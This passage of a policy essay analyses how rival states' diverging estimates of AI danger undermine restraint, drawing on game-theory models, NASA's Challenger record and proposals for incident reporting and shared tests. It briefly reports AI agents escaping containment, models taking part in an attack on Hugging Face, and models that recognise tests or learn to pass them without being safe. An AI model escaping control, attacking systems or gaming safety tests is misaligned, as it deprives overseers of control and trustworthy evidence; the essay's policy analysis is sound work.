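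If the slow state follows its rival, neither state is holding back at that level of capability. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible developers to cut corners. Officials who have decided to build a system also have a motive to believe that it is safe. The slow state may then raise its estimate of the danger threshold to match its rival's, which would close the gap without any new evidence about the danger.

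Pressing for a halt gets harder after every harmless step. Suppose the slow state warns before each step that it carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. The fast state's own estimate is 2 percent, but at first it considers both estimates equally likely to be right. After five harmless steps it should give the slow state's estimate a 27 percent chance of being right, and after ten steps 12 percent. If the danger begins at the eleventh step, the slow state will be least persuasive when its warning is most needed. The slow state may also feel misjudged if it expects harm to be delayed, because ten harmless steps would then have hardly tested its warnings.

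Experts disagree about how likely an attack is. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that either country may fear being subjugated by the other's superintelligence, or fear what the system itself might do to humanity, and that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. Katzke and Futerman think a state might gamble on a limited strike, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope that the war would stay limited too. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a state would attack, since an attack might not stop the project, both countries have nuclear weapons, and policymakers who have never seen a superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They point out that this complacency makes an attack less likely but adds to the danger of losing control of the system, because states underestimate that risk.

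If upward drift leads a fast state to stop believing in the danger, the state will probably see a threat of sabotage as an attempt to steal its lead, and may retaliate. But the threat is more credible when the state making it is truly alarmed. MAIM could therefore restrain the fast state for a while after shared fear no longer does, though at a greater risk of war.

Even if nobody attacks, the less worried state decides how far AI goes, as long as it can build the next system. When several actors judge a risk separately, the least cautious one determines the outcome, which Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse." If the average of two states' estimates of the threshold is about right, the higher estimate overshoots the true threshold by half the gap. A gap that grows from 6 points to 20 raises the overshoot from 3 points to 10. If both estimates are too low, however, the less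 worried state may be closer to the truth, and both states lose the benefits of safe progress because of its rival's caution.

### How an agreement can fail without cheating

Suppose two states each estimate a 15 percent chance of losing control at the next level of capability. With the values used earlier, +10 for sole possession of a controlled superintelligence and −100 for loss of control, each expects −6.5 from racing while the other holds back. They agree to stop, and both keep the agreement.

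Several quiet years later, the fast state puts the chance at 5 percent and the slow state puts it at 12 percent. Racing is now worth +4.5 to the fast state and −3.2 to the slow one. Inspectors would find that both had honoured every clause, but the fast state no longer has a reason of its own to stay in the agreement. The slow state could offer it something in return, such as trade concessions, but the offer has to grow as the fast state's estimate falls. At 1 percent, it has to be worth about 8.9, nearly twice as much as at 5 percent.

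The two states are also likely to misjudge each other's motives, and they could lose trust in each other even though neither has lied. When the fast state asks to raise the limit, the slow state may conclude that its rival never meant to keep the agreement. If the request is refused, the fast state may conclude that the talk of danger was always a way to hold it back.

### Rivals who share an unknown limit

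An economic model shows why a shared fear can restrain rivals, and how much that restraint depends on the fear being shared. *Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert 2017) describes several users of a freshwater reservoir near the sea. Rain refills it every year, but if the users together draw it down too far, saltwater will spoil it for good. They know that the amount they have drawn so far is safe, but not how much more they could safely draw. Each year every user takes an equal share of that safe amount and may take extra.

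The model has two equilibria, or patterns of behaviour in which no user gains by changing course alone. In the cautious one, users stay at the safe level once it is high enough, because a user who takes more while the others hold back gets a little extra water but risks the whole future supply. In the aggressive one, all users empty the reservoir at once, because a user who expects the others to do so gains nothing by saving water. The cautious equilibrium is fairly robust. In one example with ten users, holding back is the better choice over a wide range of safe levels, even for a user who sees a 50 percent chance that all the others will take all they can.

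Before they settle down, however, the users usually test further than they should, because a user who takes extra water keeps all of it while everyone shares the added risk of ruin. A harmless test also shows the other users that a higher level is safe. Users ignore this benefit to others when deciding how far to test, which pushes them to test too little, but Diekert finds that the effect of sharing the risk is stronger in most cases.

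His formulas can be used to compare a single owner with two rivals. In this example, the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and each year counts for 80 percent as much as the year before.

| Level known to be safe | Level a single owner would go to | Level two cautious rivals would go to |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 47 |
| 30 | 39 | 45 |
| 40 | 40 | 43 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

The rivals' steps shrink as the safe level rises, from 27 points to 15, to 3 and then to none. Users who already draw plenty of water have more to lose from a collapse and less to gain from drawing more. Similarly, a state that already benefits greatly from AI has less reason to gamble on the next system, so sharing those benefits widely could support restraint. But the reservoir's users don't gain power over one another by drawing more water. If states want more capable AI mainly to get ahead of a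 rival, present benefits will do less to discourage the next step.

In the model, users test at most once and then stop for good, because splitting an increase into several steps would delay the benefits without reducing the risk. AI developers plainly have not stopped after one test. Diekert shows that repeated testing can occur if the amount available to take grows over time, much as better chips and methods have increased the capability within developers' reach. He adds that real users have strong reasons to move first if they expect the temptation to increase and doubt that the others will resist it.

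In Diekert's model, all users start with the same beliefs about where the limit lies and learn the same thing from every safe step. That assumption fails if rivals' estimates rise by different amounts. In the example with two rivals, each is content to stay put once the safe level reaches about 43 percent of the highest value it thinks the limit could have. If both believe the limit is below 100, both will stay put from 43 onwards. If one comes to believe the limit could be as high as 160, it will stay put only from about 69. Between 43 and 69, it would go further even if it were certain that its rival would not. Diekert leaves differing beliefs to later research, but suspects that some users would then refuse to test while others continued.

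Restraint can also weaken when both states' estimates rise together. Diekert proves that when collapse seems less likely, users test further and the cautious equilibrium holds over a smaller range of safe levels. He also assumes, as Liski and Salanié do, that the hazard rate never falls, so his proof that users settle at a safe level does not apply to states with heavy-tailed beliefs.

### What models of an AI race leave out

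The best-known model of an AI race also takes beliefs about risk as given. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams that can each build powerful AI sooner by skimping on safety. Disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams, more enmity between them, or better information about one another's capabilities. The last of these matters for any remedy that relies on openness. In the model, every team knows how much danger a given cut in safety adds, so no team can grow complacent while another stays worried.

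Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma likewise depends on states recognizing that an AI able to win a war could also ruin its makers. As a state's estimate of the danger threshold rises, it can lose sight of the risk to itself while still believing in the military advantage. After years of harmless progress, its government may be surer than ever that superintelligence would win a war, and also believe that its engineers can control it. It would then still have a reason to race but no longer have that reason to hold back. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. That restraint too would be hard to sustain once one state had stopped fearing the next system.

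In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) comes closer to the problem of changing beliefs by modelling the contest between the United States and China as a series of interactions. He finds that risks that accumulate over the series could create conditions for cooperation. Real governments would have to notice the accumulation to cooperate for this reason, but a government that takes each harmless round as reassurance will think the total risk is falling.

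Some evidence from role-play suggests that beliefs affect how aggressively officials would act. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. Participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. They were disagreeing about the advantage of being first, though, and we can't tell from the exercises whether a disagreement about the danger would have divided them as much.

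### Whether states would race anyway

Many analysts think that states would race even if they agreed about the danger. If so, the gap between their estimates would hardly matter. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. The American research organisation RAND has modelled the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country may speed up because it fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive advantage.

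The disagreement is partly about how much sole possession is worth. If it is worth +10, the break-even chance of losing control is about 9 percent, so a state that puts the chance at 5 percent would race and one that puts it at 15 percent would not. If it is worth +100, the break-even chance is 50 percent, and both states would race, as would two states that agreed on 40 percent. A gap between two states' estimates affects their behaviour only when the estimates fall on different sides of the break-even point. RAND's model also allows for this, since its summary describes a second outcome in which both governments decide that the risks of going faster outweigh the benefits of being first, and cooperate.

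So far, neither the United States nor China has acted as though winning the race to superintelligence were worth any risk. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to get there first, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This evidence is weak, because governments that did not expect superintelligence soon would act the same way. They could become much less restrained once they did expect it.

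The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress towards AGI could be stabilising. According to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she traces the danger largely to the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states are most likely to miscalculate. A shorter period would give rival states' estimates of the danger threshold less time to diverge. But it would also leave less time for delayed harm to appear and for engineers to improve safeguards, so the states might agree sooner on a wrong estimate.

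### Limits fixed in advance

If a government sets a limit before it has a system to release, it is less likely to treat earlier harmless releases as proof that the next one is safe, as NASA did with shuttle flights that survived O-ring damage. The rule should also state what would raise or lower the limit, including how much a harmless year counts. The limit should be able to rise, since some of the computing thresholds people proposed in 2023 were clearly too low.

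Such limits have a mixed record. OpenAI's Critical threshold and the recombinant DNA rules both stayed in place until there was evidence to act on, but at NASA the manager who imposed the launch constraint also kept waiving it. This suggests that people who want to proceed should not have the power to waive the limit. All these examples come from within one country, so they are weaker evidence about limits that bind two rivals.

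Rival states could agree that the limit rises only when both consent. The slow state would like this rule, but the fast state would object that it gives a veto to whichever government is more afraid. The fast state might find the rule more acceptable if the limit lapsed after two years unless both renewed it, because the slow state would then have to keep producing evidence for its fears. But the limit could lapse just when the fast state had become overconfident.

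Some Americans would refuse any joint rule. NIPP (2026), the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, so common regulations would burden the United States more than China. A limit that inspectors could check would partly answer this objection. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about inspection because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That expectation has become harder to defend, since a model that OpenAI never meant to release and a model that became a public product both took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would be much harder to monitor.

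### New safety evidence for each generation

Requiring fresh evidence of safety for every new system discourages states from judging a more capable system by the record of older ones. *Challenger*'s launch shows the risk of relying on an old record, because every earlier shuttle flight had launched in much warmer weather. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, which shows that fresh evidence can change a decision before any harm occurs. A state can adopt this rule without waiting for its rival, so it is easier to start than a treaty.

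A government worried about losing the race may reject the rule as too burdensome. Monitoring alone takes a good deal of computing power, as OpenAI found. A fast state will also think much of the testing is redundant, since it is already confident. And if models behave well because they recognise a test, the new evidence will be misleading.

The results could help the rival as well. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share ways of preventing that. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which stop unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. A state that shared a better method of containing AI agents would raise the true threshold for both countries and show some goodwill. It might hesitate if the method also made AI more useful, because the rival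 could use it to catch up.

### Joint incident reports

Incident reports can narrow gaps that arise when two states have seen different records. In the earlier example, one unreported escape left a leader and a follower with opposite views of the same containment, and a report would have brought their views close together. Such a gap has already existed, since outsiders knew nothing of OpenAI's escaped agents in the early summer of 2026.

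The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of certain accidents that might involve a nuclear detonation. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) places the new American and Chinese incident channel in the same tradition of confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. Lonergan notes that the channel has no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development.

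Either state might stay silent because reporting an incident would reveal what its systems can do and how badly it guards them. Lonergan adds that China considers AI's risks to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security, which could make some incidents too embarrassing to report. Officials also cannot report incidents that their companies have failed to notice.

News of a harmless near-miss tends to make people relax, so a useful report of one would say how far the system got, what stopped it, and whether the safeguard that stopped it was designed to do so. Even then, if two states weigh safeguards and breakdowns differently, their estimates of the danger threshold could move further apart after they read it.

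### Shared tests and outside investigators

Shared tests are meant to reduce disagreement about what evidence means. Two governments that run the same test can still disagree if one takes a perfect score as proof of safety and the other suspects that the model detected the test. They would need to agree beforehand on what each result would imply, including results that seem too good. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and OpenAI separately reached similar doubts about biology in 2025, which gives some reason to think such agreement is possible.

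Shared tests could do harm by revealing that the race is close, if Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. The two governments could share only their test methods and whether a model passed, but each would have to trust the other's report. If both governments rely on the same test, there is also a risk that models will learn to pass it without being safe. Both estimates of the danger threshold would then rise, and the gap between them would stay small while the danger grew.

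Outside investigators provide a check on organisations that judge their own warnings. The *Challenger* commission found a temperature pattern that launch managers had missed, and METR gave outsiders an account of the Hugging Face attack that did not come only from OpenAI. Both investigations began only after something had gone badly wrong. Investigators could do more to keep rival states' estimates close if they also examined years without serious incidents.

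A rival would have good reason to see foreign investigators as spies, since people who can check a model's safeguards can often learn how to copy or attack it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept the monitoring needed for a ban on superintelligence. Each government could begin with investigators from its own country who are independent of the companies, and publish their methods for the other to criticise. Some people in China seem willing to talk. A text from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that no country can manage the most serious AI risks alone. Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing Chinese experts into the existing international forums on AI safety. Experts from both countries could examine the same incidents in those forums before either government had to let the other's inspectors into a data centre.
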